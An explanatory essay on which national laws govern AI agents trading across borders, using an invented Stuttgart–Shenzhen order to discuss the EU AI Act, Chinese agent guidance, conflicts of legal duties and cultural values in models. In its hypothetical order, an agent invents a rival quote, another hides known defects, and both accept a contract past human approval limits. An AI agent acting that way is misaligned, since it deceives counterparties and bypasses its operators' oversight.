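# How AI agents under different national laws interact on shared platforms

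## What happens when agents from different legal regimes meet

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for someone, such as searching a catalogue, sending messages or placing an order. Older trading and booking programs also acted for people, but they followed steps that a programmer had fixed in advance. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explain that an agent works out its own steps towards a goal a person gives it, and can then deal with online services and other agents for long periods without anyone intervening. Today's agents run on large language models, which can give different outputs for the same input, so the agents' behaviour is hard to predict.

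An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. The developer, which built the agent or the model inside it, is often a different company in another country. A legal regime is the set of binding rules that a state, or a bloc such as the European Union, applies to an agent, its developer or its operator.

Agents of different operators interact on shared marketplaces, messaging services and agent networks, which have their own rules. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) write that such rules cover which actions the platform permits, what information agents can see, who settles conflicts and what follows from a violation. But a platform has far less power than a state. The owner of a marketplace can close an account, but cannot exempt a German firm from German law. There is also no common register of participants.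 According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, no party has the standing to issue and revoke agent identities across an open population.

Much of what makes dealings run smoothly is in neither the law nor the platform's terms. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect others to follow, whether or not it is law. A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem, where agreeing on one option matters more than which option it is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the example of which side of the road to drive on. Either side is safe as long as everyone drives on the same one.

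### An invented order from Shenzhen

The order and firms in this example are invented. A pump maker in Stuttgart needs 4,000 aluminium housings and has its purchasing agent look for them on a marketplace run by a Singapore company. A supplier in Shenzhen has a sales agent on the same marketplace, and a carrier from the United States has a logistics agent there that sells space on ships to Hamburg. Staff at the three firms have set prices, limits and deadlines, and they expect to hear from their agents only when there is a deal or a problem.

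The purchasing agent first posts a specification, and the marketplace returns a shortlist of sellers. A Chinese trade-press article, TMTPost's *2026，跨境电商奔向“Agent 2 Agent”时刻*, describes much the same step at a trade fair in Jakarta in June 2026. A buyer entered a request on a phone, the buyer's agent picked possible suppliers from a thousand or more stands, and a seller's agent asked about quantity, budget and delivery.

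In the invented order, the deal can fail before the agents discuss price. The Stuttgart firm wants to know whom the sales agent represents, and industry practice tends towards telling the firm, or at least the platform. China has built a different kind of system, which He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who helped build it, describe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. This national identity system ties an agent to a verified legal person without revealing that person's identity to the platform or the trading partner. A legal authority can learn the identity only by compelling two separate government agencies to disclose it. The system had not launched when the paper was written, so it was not yet clear how sellers would use it. A supplier presumably has to name itself by the time it signs a contract, but a purchasing agent instructed to skip unnamed sellers would drop this one during the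 search.

Suppose it gets through, and the sales agent quotes 11 dollars apiece, "FOB", delivery by 05/06. (Real exporters are starting to automate negotiation. Yicai Global's *AI Is Transforming How China's Foreign Trade Sector Does Business*, a report from the Canton Fair in October 2026, describes AI use there moving from searches to preliminary negotiations.) The carrier's agent reads the date as 6 May and the purchasing agent reads it as 5 June. The ambiguity of "FOB" is more serious. In the Incoterms, the standard vocabulary of international trade, it means that the seller bears the risk until the goods are on board a ship at the port of export. American domestic traders also write "FOB destination", which means that the seller bears the risk until the goods arrive.

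When the agents start negotiating the price, the purchasing agent could claim to have a cheaper quote that does not exist. Whether it does depends partly on how its developer trained the model. The sales agent, which may run on a model trained quite differently, has records of cracked housings in an earlier batch, and nobody has asked about them.

The sales agent replies, "OK, 10.60, we will arrange," and the purchasing agent logs an acceptance. But the Shenzhen seller treats nothing as final until a deposit arrives, and the Stuttgart buyer requires a manager to approve anything over 30,000 euros. Under the marketplace's terms, an order binds both sides once each agent has sent an accept command, and neither can reverse it. Both agents send the command, so the carrier's agent sees a final order and books the container.

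When payment is due, the purchasing agent can pay only accounts on a list the firm has filed with its bank. The carrier's agent checks the names of everyone involved against US sanctions lists and declines the cargo if one matches. If it doesn't explain the refusal, the other two agents won't know the reason. If the payment clears, the Stuttgart firm wants the whole exchange on file for its auditors, including the names of the supplier's staff, but the marketplace deletes its chats after ninety days. The supplier's lawyers may also object to sending those names out of China.

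The closest real example is from November 2026. According to Sber, Russia's largest bank, as reported in TASS's *AI agents of Russia, India made cross-border deal on Sber platform*, an agent of the Russian fertiliser producer PhosAgro bought 100 tonnes of a chemical reagent from an agent of the Indian company Pharcos for more than 30 million rupees (about 323,000 dollars). The buyer's agent asked for an offer, and the two agents negotiated price, volume and delivery. Each had bank-grade identification and a digital signature. The payment system enforced spending limits and a list of permitted counterparties, and a blockchain, a ledger designed to resist later changes, recorded the main events. According to Argumenty i Fakty's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, each country's part of that record stayed in that country, and people monitored the process and approved the result.

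This deal is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sber presented it at its own conference, and *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (Chugueva, 2026) lists it among the demonstrations there. PhosAgro's chief executive told Argumenty i Fakty that his company and its Indian colleagues had developed the two agents together, so this was hardly an encounter between unrelated agents on an open market. Neither that newspaper nor TASS mentions any conflict between the two countries' laws or between the ways the two agents behaved.

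### Legal duties, learned values and working conventions

The carrier has a legal duty to run the sanctions check, and the state that imposes this duty can punish the carrier for a breach. The agent itself has no such duty because AI systems are not currently legal persons, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. An agent follows a law only as far as someone has made it do so through its design, instructions or restrictions. Two agents whose operators are subject to the same statute can therefore behave quite differently if one operator did this work badly.

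The fictitious quote and the cracked housings raise a question of learned values, the dispositions about honesty, fairness, privacy or harm that a model acquires in training. Developers typically write a specification of how the model should behave and then, as Kolt and colleagues describe, use human and AI feedback to score its outputs against that specification. The resulting values stay with the model wherever it is deployed. If the Stuttgart firm and the Shenzhen supplier both licensed the same model, their agents would probably bluff, or decline to bluff, in much the same way, regardless of German and Chinese law. If the supplier switched to another model, its agent's behavior could change without any change in the law.

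Date order and what counts as a "yes" are working conventions. Neither firm cares whether the day or the month comes first, so the problem disappears once both agents are told which format is in use.

Sorting the differences this way is useful because each kind needs a very different remedy. Two agents can settle a date format in one message, but they can't agree to skip a sanctions check, because the carrier has no right to waive it. Operators have some control over differences in values. An operator can tell its agent to disclose defects, or choose another model, though it can't always see what values a model has kept from training.

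Some behavior fits more than one category. Lying about a rival quote may be unlawful as well as something the model has learned to avoid, and "FOB" is trade jargon that becomes an obligation once it is in a contract. The agent on the other side may also be unable to tell which category applies. When the sales agent won't send the names of the supplier's staff, Chinese law may forbid it, the model may have learned to guard personal data, or the supplier may never have done it before, and the message can look identical in each case. If the purchasing agent mistakes a legal duty for a habit, it will keep pushing when it should stop. If it mistakes a habit for a legal duty, it will give up a deal it could have had.

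### An agent has no nationality of its own

We call the purchasing agent "the German agent" for convenience, but it is neither a German citizen nor a registered company. Kolt and colleagues list the places that could determine an AI system's jurisdiction: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected by its actions are. In the invented order, these could easily be in different countries.

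| Fact about the purchasing agent | In the invented order | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained its model | United States |
| Operator | The pump maker in Stuttgart | Germany |
| User | An employee who typed the request at the firm's plant in Brno | Czech Republic |
| Server | The data centre where the agent runs | Ireland |
| Place of effect | The factory that starts casting housings | China |

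Different laws attach to different rows of this table, and several can apply at once. The list can also grow while the agent works. For example, a purchasing agent could well start a helper agent on a server in a sixth country. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) includes agents created by other agents, and copies, in its definition of an agent. It is also unsettled who gets to choose the relevant row. Kolt and colleagues name legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities.

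A trading partner can't look up which legal regime an agent belongs to. Current protocols, the technical rules by which agents connect, let an agent show that it exists and that somebody authorised it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, they do not establish who bears legal responsibility for the agent or under what legal authority it acted. "An agent from the German legal regime" therefore usually means an agent with a German operator, and anyone who means the developer, the user, the server or the place of effect needs to say so.

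States already contest such links for the companies that make agents. Manus, which offers a popular general-purpose agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the US company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission still ordered the parties to undo the purchase, which was worth around 2 billion dollars according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) described it as unclear at the time whether Beijing could block the sale of a company that had already left. The parties unwound the deal anyway, according to *China Nixes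 Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. The dispute was over who may own the technology, so it leaves open which country's law governs a Manus agent that books a hotel in Lisbon for someone in Toronto.

### Where the evidence comes from

Court cases offer the firmest evidence, but there are very few. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned an English company whose software traded cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine, a Singapore company. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own quoting program, which lost its feed of outside prices. As a result, the English company's software sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate in thirteen trades, with no human directly involved in making the contracts. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, but the court held that it had no right to do so under terms stating that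 filled orders were irreversible.

That is a real cross-border dispute about machine-made contracts and a platform's rules, and it provides a precedent for the marketplace's no-reversal term in the Shenzhen order. The precedent applies imperfectly to AI agents. The judges gave weight to the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and this cannot be assumed of an agent that runs on a language model. None of the issues on appeal concerned which country's law applied.

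Researchers can observe many agents at once on live platforms, but with less certainty about what drives the agents' behavior. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites press reports of 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But Lee and colleagues caution that researchers can't tell from Moltbook's public traces how far the agents decide things for themselves and how far their users prompt each post.

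Simulations allow more control, and Hammond and colleagues ran one that bears directly on national differences. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle. They fine-tuned another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull to the left. A separate model described each road scene, and the two copies chose their moves. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both copies had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, so the experiment isolates the effect of conflicting conventions.

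The "Indian" model had Indian rules in its training data but no legal duty to follow them, and no Indian court could fine anyone for what it did. Nearly all simulated agents are in the same position. Real laws seldom bind them, and they have no operator who could lose a licence or money. Simulations can therefore show how values and conventions conflict, but they are much less useful for showing how firms under real legal pressure would set up their agents. Many simulations are also small. The economic ones that Lee and colleagues review often have just two agents in a market with a fixed protocol.

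Most of the material on legal duties, then, is argument. Lawyers can compare two statutes and show that no single way of completing an order would satisfy both, and theorists can prove that certain strategies fail against each other, but neither method shows how often this happens. Better data would require cooperation that hardly exists. SIPRI researchers found no framework that requires or even enables AI laboratories to test their agents against one another's, and according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, organisations that discover incidents internally systematically fail to share what they learn.

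## Which laws apply to an agent, and when they conflict

States regulate agents through the companies and people behind them. Each state chooses its own connecting factor, the fact that ties a case to its law, such as where a company has its seat or where somebody uses an AI system's output. But some of the best-known official documents on agents aren't binding. So before asking whether the laws conflict in the Shenzhen order, it helps to work out which rules apply to it and whether they are binding.

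### The EU: where somebody uses the output

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

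Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists seven groups to which the Act applies, and most cross-border cases fall under three of them. The Act covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It covers deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

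Summaries of this rule can be broader than its text. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a paper on how companies should manage the identities of their AI systems, says that the Act applies to any organisation "affecting persons in the EU". Article 2 does list affected persons in the EU among those to whom the Act applies, but affecting them does not by itself bring a company abroad under the Act. If a Shenzhen manufacturer used an agent in China to decide to stop buying from a Bavarian toolmaker, people in Bavaria would be affected, but probably no one there would be using the agent's output.

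It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to a foreign operator that never intended its output to be used in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), a law-journal paper, compares a recital, an explanatory passage placed before the Act's articles, with the corresponding article. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article says only "is used". Only the article's wording would cover an operator that never meant to deal with Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a middle position. Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself make the Act apply to a foreign provider that hasn't marketed its system there, and the transparency duties bind a foreign deployer only if it foresees that the output will reach the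 EU. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

On this reading, the Act probably covers the Shenzhen supplier, which quotes prices to German buyers on purpose. But a company can be covered by the Act and still have very few duties under it. The table shows how Article 50, which contains the Act's transparency duties, applies to the invented order.

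| Party | Why the Act may apply | What Article 50 requires of it here |
|---|---|---|
| US company that trained the purchasing agent's model | It places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Nothing directly, because Article 50 covers systems, not models |
| Stuttgart pump maker | It is a deployer in the EU, and also a provider if it built the agent | If it built the agent, a design that tells people they are dealing with an AI |
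| Developer of the sales agent | It sells the agent in the EU, or a firm in the EU uses the agent's output | The same design duty |
| Shenzhen supplier | A firm in the EU uses its agent's quotes | Nothing as a deployer, because deployers' duties concern deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and some published texts |
| Singapore marketplace | Probably none, if it only passes messages on | Nothing |

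*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 50 kept its start date of 2 August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form. An agent that buys aluminium housings is not obviously high-risk, so Article 50's disclosure duty matters more to this order than the high-risk duties.

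### When no human is in the conversation

The disclosure duty is in the first paragraph of the EU AI Act's article *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Providers must design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning humans rather than companies, so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Read literally, the article doesn't require the sales agent to tell the purchasing agent anything. The European Commission agrees for backend calls between agents, provided nobody intends the output to reach a human.

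Commercial deals between agents often do reach a human. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, explains that the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act still applies if the exchange between machines is one link in a chain that ends with a human. The European Commission also wants an agent that can interact with people while negotiating or concluding contracts to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This goes beyond the Act's wording. Article 50(1) doesn't mention the person behind the agent, and, as Lexgo points out, the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas the Commission's test is whether an agent is "capable" of it.

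The Shenzhen order comes to 42,400 dollars, so it needs a manager's approval at the pump maker. If the manager opens the chat and questions the sales agent, a natural person is clearly involved. If the manager reads only a summary from the firm's own purchasing agent, it is less clear whether one is. The European Commission excludes people who see an AI's output without interacting with it, but includes agents that work with other agents that talk to people. It advises providers who can't predict what will happen to have the agent disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a human is reasonably likely. A cautious developer would probably have the agent do so in its first message.

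Other duties to people don't depend on who is in the chat. An engineer in Shenzhen named in the log is a natural person even if only agents ever read it. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves EU data-protection law in force, so the pump maker still has to handle the engineer's name lawfully.

The Act deals poorly with harm that arises from the interaction between agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. One of their examples is a risk that emerges only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful on its own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mentions this kind of risk, but they find no guidance in it on what a model provider should do or whether the provider is responsible. If the interaction between the two agents in the Shenzhen order produced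 a terrible contract, the firms would have to rely mainly on contract law.

### China: the Opinions of May 2026 and the laws behind them

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other national bodies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. Even when the agent decides by itself, the user keeps the right to know and the final say, and the agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

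The Opinions don't assign specific decisions to these groups. The Shenzhen supplier might let its agent answer catalogue questions freely, require authorisation for discounts and have staff sign contracts, while a competitor might divide the decisions differently. The marketplace's no-reversal term also limits the user's final say, because staff can exercise it only if the agent asks them before it accepts.

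Under the Opinions, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulator are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and can apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform and industry rules. Selling pump housings looks closer to these lower-risk uses, but the Opinions don't place ordinary trade between businesses in either group.

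China's Implementation Opinions on AI agents probably have very little legal force so far. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes them as a measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for adoption of agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. Much of the text consists of instructions for officials to "study", "explore" or "improve" something, and the provisions on security and oversight contain no penalty and no start date. At least one account treats the Opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026, but that is when China's separate rules on human-like AI services took effect.

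The Opinions may still become law one part at a time. They support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and they set out plans for agent registries and protocols. A supplier that ignored them entirely would also risk trouble with the regulators who wrote them. But any legal prohibitions in force today come from other Chinese laws.

Kurtz and Krawiecka name three basic Chinese statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. These bind the Shenzhen supplier because it is in China. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 extended the Cybersecurity Law to foreign organisations and individuals whose activities endanger network security in mainland China. This connecting factor is much narrower than the EU's. Buying housings does not endanger network security, so most Chinese rules would affect the German pump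 maker indirectly, through what the supplier may send or sign.

### The United States and Singapore

The United States has no federal statute on AI agents. A presidential order of December 2025 signalled that the federal government might try to override state AI laws it considers excessive, but Kurtz and Krawiecka note that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. Companies therefore have to comply with each state's laws separately. As of April 2026, their paper listed California, Texas, Colorado and Illinois as states with rules on transparency, accountability and documentation, and Colorado's were due to start on 30 June.

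The state laws differ in whom they cover as well as what they require. Texas's act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. A Shenzhen supplier that sold housings to a firm in Houston could well be covered. The EU's approach is similar. Federal laws that predate agents apply to them as they do to any other tool, so the carrier's agent has to check US sanctions lists even though no statute mentions agents.

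Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a standard card on which a company states what an agent can do, what it may do and when it must hand over to a human. They also describe four levels of autonomy, each with stricter governance than the last. They count the framework among those that companies "must simultaneously satisfy", but it is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a short note, contrasts Singapore's "bottom-up" approach with China's "top-down" one. Neither document seems to forbid anything in the Shenzhen order. Singapore's legal authority over the order comes from its ordinary law, particularly if the marketplace's terms choose Singapore law for disputes.

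### A test for a conflict of duties

People often call laws conflicting when the laws only differ, or when complying with all of them is expensive. Set notation distinguishes these cases from actual conflict.

Suppose that n legal regimes apply to a deal. Let A be the set of all courses of action open to the parties. One course covers everything that every party does, from the first message to the deletion of the last record, and refusing to deal is a course too. For each regime i, let P_i be the courses that it permits. If a law requires something, P_i leaves out every course without it. If a law forbids something, P_i leaves out every course that contains it. The courses that are lawful under all the regimes are then

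J = P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ … ∩ P_n

Let C be the courses in which the deal goes through. There is a conflict of duties when

C ∩ J = ∅

In words, no way of completing the deal satisfies every law that applies to it.

The definition covers all the parties together because a deal can be impossible even if no single firm faces contradictory orders. For example, German law might bind only the pump maker and Chinese law only the supplier. If the pump maker must obtain a document that the supplier must not send, each firm can obey its own law, but they can't trade. The legal force of the Chinese Opinions also matters under this definition, because guidance removes nothing from P_i, however strongly worded.

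The test is most reliable for rules with definite content. Laws often require what is "necessary" or "reasonable", and if no court has ruled on what that means for an agent, the exact contents of P_i may be unknown.

### Three cases from the Shenzhen order

Disclosure laws can differ without conflicting. Suppose the buyer's law requires the sales agent to name the supplier whenever a human joins the chat, roughly as the Commission reads Article 50, while the supplier's law lets the agent stay anonymous, as the planned Chinese identity system described earlier would. An agent that names the supplier complies with both laws, because the second allows anonymity but doesn't require it. Similarly, if one country requires firms to keep records for at least six months and another for at least twelve, keeping them for twelve months satisfies both. A company can follow the strictest rule everywhere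 as long as all the differences are of this sort.

Personal data can make it harder to comply with both laws. Suppose the buyer's law requires a negotiation record that lets auditors tell the participants apart, and the supplier's law forbids sending employees' names abroad without their consent. The supplier could ask for consent, or its agent could replace each name with a code and keep the key in Shenzhen. Either course is lawful under both rules, so C ∩ J is not empty and there is no conflict of duties.

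The deal may fail anyway. If the next-cheapest supplier charges 11.30 dollars per housing, buying from Shenzhen saves the pump maker 70 cents apiece, or 2,800 dollars on the order. If the coding system costs 5,000 dollars, it isn't worth building for one order, though it might be for ten.

Now suppose one invented law requires a firm to keep the agents' logs for six months and another requires it to delete them within 30 days. The firm can't obey both, so it will break one of them whenever a negotiation creates a log that both laws cover.

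Laws that appear to contradict each other, as these do, may not conflict in an actual deal. If the six-month rule covers only the pump maker's copy and the 30-day rule only the supplier's, each firm can follow its own rule. The laws conflict only if both cover the same copy, or if one makes a firm answerable for its partner's copy. Even then, an exception in the deletion law for records that a foreign law requires would remove the conflict.

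### Conflicts that look like lost sales

In the logging case, the only lawful course left is for the agents not to negotiate, because then there is no log to keep or delete. Refusing to deal is lawful in most commercial settings, since few laws oblige a firm to sell housings to a stranger. So J usually contains refusal even when C ∩ J is empty.

This makes conflicts of duties hard to observe. The supplier's lawyers tell it to exclude German buyers, its sales agent stops answering them, and the pump maker's shortlist has one fewer name. There is no fine or lawsuit to study. The pump maker would see the same shortlist if the coding system had cost too much, or if the supplier had excluded German buyers because it misread the law. Court records would therefore miss many conflicts, and a count of failed deals would include many that failed for other reasons.

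Refusing a job can also break the law, most clearly when sanctions are involved. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. If the carrier's agent refuses the housings because the supplier is on a US sanctions list, the carrier obeys US law but may break Chinese law. The risk is serious if the carrier has staff or assets in China. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 similarly forbids EU firms to comply with certain US sanctions concerning Cuba and Iran. In such cases J itself can be empty, because the carrier breaks a law whether it carries the goods or refuses them.

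### Testing the "irreconcilable" duties

Kurtz and Krawiecka give the most detailed account of conflicts between EU, US and Chinese rules for AI identities. Their Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy (MIGT) divides the subject into six areas. They rate two areas as low conflict, two as moderate and two as high, defining "high" as irreconcilable obligations. They based the ratings on a comparison of legal frameworks, and the ratings table gives no example of a firm that could not comply.

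The first high rating is for the conflict between trade-secret protection in the EU and the US and China's algorithm filing, under which some AI services must explain their algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration. But trade-secret law mainly protects an owner against other people who take or reveal the secret, and doesn't normally forbid the owner to show it to a regulator. A developer that files gives up some secrecy, which may be a good reason to stay out of China, but it can obey all three regimes. A company that has licensed somebody else's algorithm is in a worse position because its contract may forbid disclosure, though the licensor can waive that restriction. The filing duty also applies only to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so it probably doesn't cover an agent selling pump housings.

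The second high rating is for extraterritorial reach, which all three jurisdictions claim. Overlapping claims increase n, the number of regimes that apply, and each extra regime either shrinks J or leaves it unchanged. But C ∩ J is empty only if one regime requires something that another forbids, and the entry gives no example of such a conflict. The entry also cites Article 4 of the AI Act for the EU's reach, but the rule on reach is in Article 2, and Article 4 covers AI literacy.

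The moderate ratings don't meet the definition either. One is for the contrast between the EU's requirement that humans can override a system and China's requirement to monitor whether its behaviour fits state content rules. A developer can build both a stop button and a content filter, and the Chinese Opinions also call for users to keep the final say. The other is for duties to keep logs, which "may conflict" with data minimisation, the EU principle that firms should hold no more personal data than they need. This conflict is more plausible, but it depends on how long firms can keep logs before they breach the principle. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, so the two aims are evidently compatible under EU law. Both ratings also rely on EU duties for high-risk systems. The paper gives August 2026 as the start date for these duties,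 but the Omnibus has since postponed them.

So none of the four entries, as stated, is a conflict of duties. Kurtz and Krawiecka may be using "irreconcilable" more loosely, since they also stress that no international body exists to resolve such differences for companies. That complaint is fair, but a firm may still be able to obey every law without such a body. Their proposal that each company keep a register of the specific requirements that conflict is more useful than the ratings, because the company would have to write down what one law requires and the other forbids.

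Such a register might include a rule from China's Data Security Law, which forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Suppose a US court orders the carrier to produce chat logs held by its Shanghai branch, and the Chinese authorities refuse approval. The carrier must then either break Chinese law by handing over the logs or defy the court by withholding them. It could have avoided this by turning down the shipment at the start, but the court order comes months after the goods have reached Hamburg.

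## How national and cultural differences enter an agent's behaviour

Whether the sales agent in the Shenzhen order mentions the cracked housings unprompted can depend on the text the developer collected, later training, controls that a state requires, the operator's instructions or the language the agents use. Many of these influences are commercial and some are legal, though people tend to call them all "culture".

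### From training data to the language of the deal

Developers usually train a language model on a large collection of general text, then on example questions and answers, and then adjust it so that its answers are useful and socially acceptable (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*). The general text supplies most of what the model can produce about haggling, gifts, holidays or the meaning of "FOB". Its contents depend largely on commerce and availability, since there is far more English text online than Vietnamese and developers take what they can get at an acceptable price. The text also carries culture, because the people who wrote it had habits and opinions. Law has less influence, mainly through copyright and data-protection rules on what developers may collect.

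Post-training, which is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining, affects how frankly the model answers, what it refuses and how hard it bargains. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a set of national traffic rules was enough to make two copies of one model block an ambulance. Developers make post-training choices mostly to sell a product, though the staff who write the examples and the people who rate the answers have their own ideas of good manners. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) suggests that heavy training to follow instructions pushes models towards Westernised defaults and makes them less responsive to a country named in the prompt. This conjecture would explain why a model can know a lot about Egypt and still answer an Egyptian user much as it answers everyone else.

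Some controls exist because a state demands them. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as incitement to subversion. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, so a company that offers a chatbot there has good reason to block it. A developer can meet such rules by removing text from the training data, training the model to refuse, or putting a filter between the model and its users.

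This choice matters when the model is used abroad. If a firm in Frankfurt runs a Chinese developer's model on its own servers, the model keeps its trained refusals but not the filter in the developer's online service. The firm's agent then follows part of a law that doesn't bind the firm. Trade in pump housings rarely involves forbidden subjects, and rules for public services may not cover a supplier's in-house agent anyway. But the agent might still have trouble processing a shipping form that lists Taiwan as a country.

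The operator's instructions also shape an agent's behaviour. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the program that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and manages its standing instructions. The Stuttgart firm sets its price limits and approval rules in the harness. Most such instructions serve commercial aims, and some serve legal ones, such as the carrier's sanctions check. Instructions can also carry cultural assumptions, some of them mistaken. *The Culture Within* (2026) tests what happens when a prompt states a norm that contradicts what the model has learned about a country. The firm's agent would face such a contradiction if a purchasing manager wrote mistaken ideas about Chinese business customs into its instructions.

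The same model can behave differently depending on the language of the deal, partly because it learned from different texts in each language and partly because it handles some languages less well. This effect is easy to overlook because the language is often chosen for other reasons. Agents from Stuttgart and Shenzhen, for example, would probably use English because it is convenient.

### A survey question put to a model

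Researchers usually measure a model's values with questions written for people. The World Values Survey, for example, which interviews people in many countries, asks respondents how important work is in their lives. The options are "very important" (1), "rather important" (2), "not very important" (3) and "not at all important" (4).

Suppose a model answers 2. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, convert such answers to a scale from 0 to 1:

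score = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option) = (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) ≈ 0.33

If the average score is 0.15 in one country and 0.35 in another (invented figures), the model's answer is closer to the second country's. With a few hundred questions, researchers can compare the model's full set of answers with each country's.

Researchers can also ask the model to answer as a person from a particular country would. This instead measures whether the model can represent other people's values, which models do poorly. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for all countries were very close together and near the middle of almost every scale, far from the survey results for real people. Asking in the country's own language usually helped.

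Newer models still understate how much everyday norms vary between societies, according to tests of GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). An operator that tells its agent to "negotiate as a Japanese buyer would" may therefore see the agent's behaviour change much less than expected.

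### Comparing models from different countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, studied models' values without asking about them directly. They had 19 models from developers in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East describe 3,991 political figures, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

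They repeated this in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, where the model supported them. They also tagged every figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation, so they could see which positions a model treated favourably without deciding in advance what to look for.

Both the language and the developer's region affected the models' answers. In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. In Russian, their answers were more critical of the West. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was a clear progressive outlier in French and Spanish, so deliberate design may have had some effect.

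The sharpest contrast was between US models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The US models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. But this comparison changes both the language and the models' country, so it can't separate their effects.

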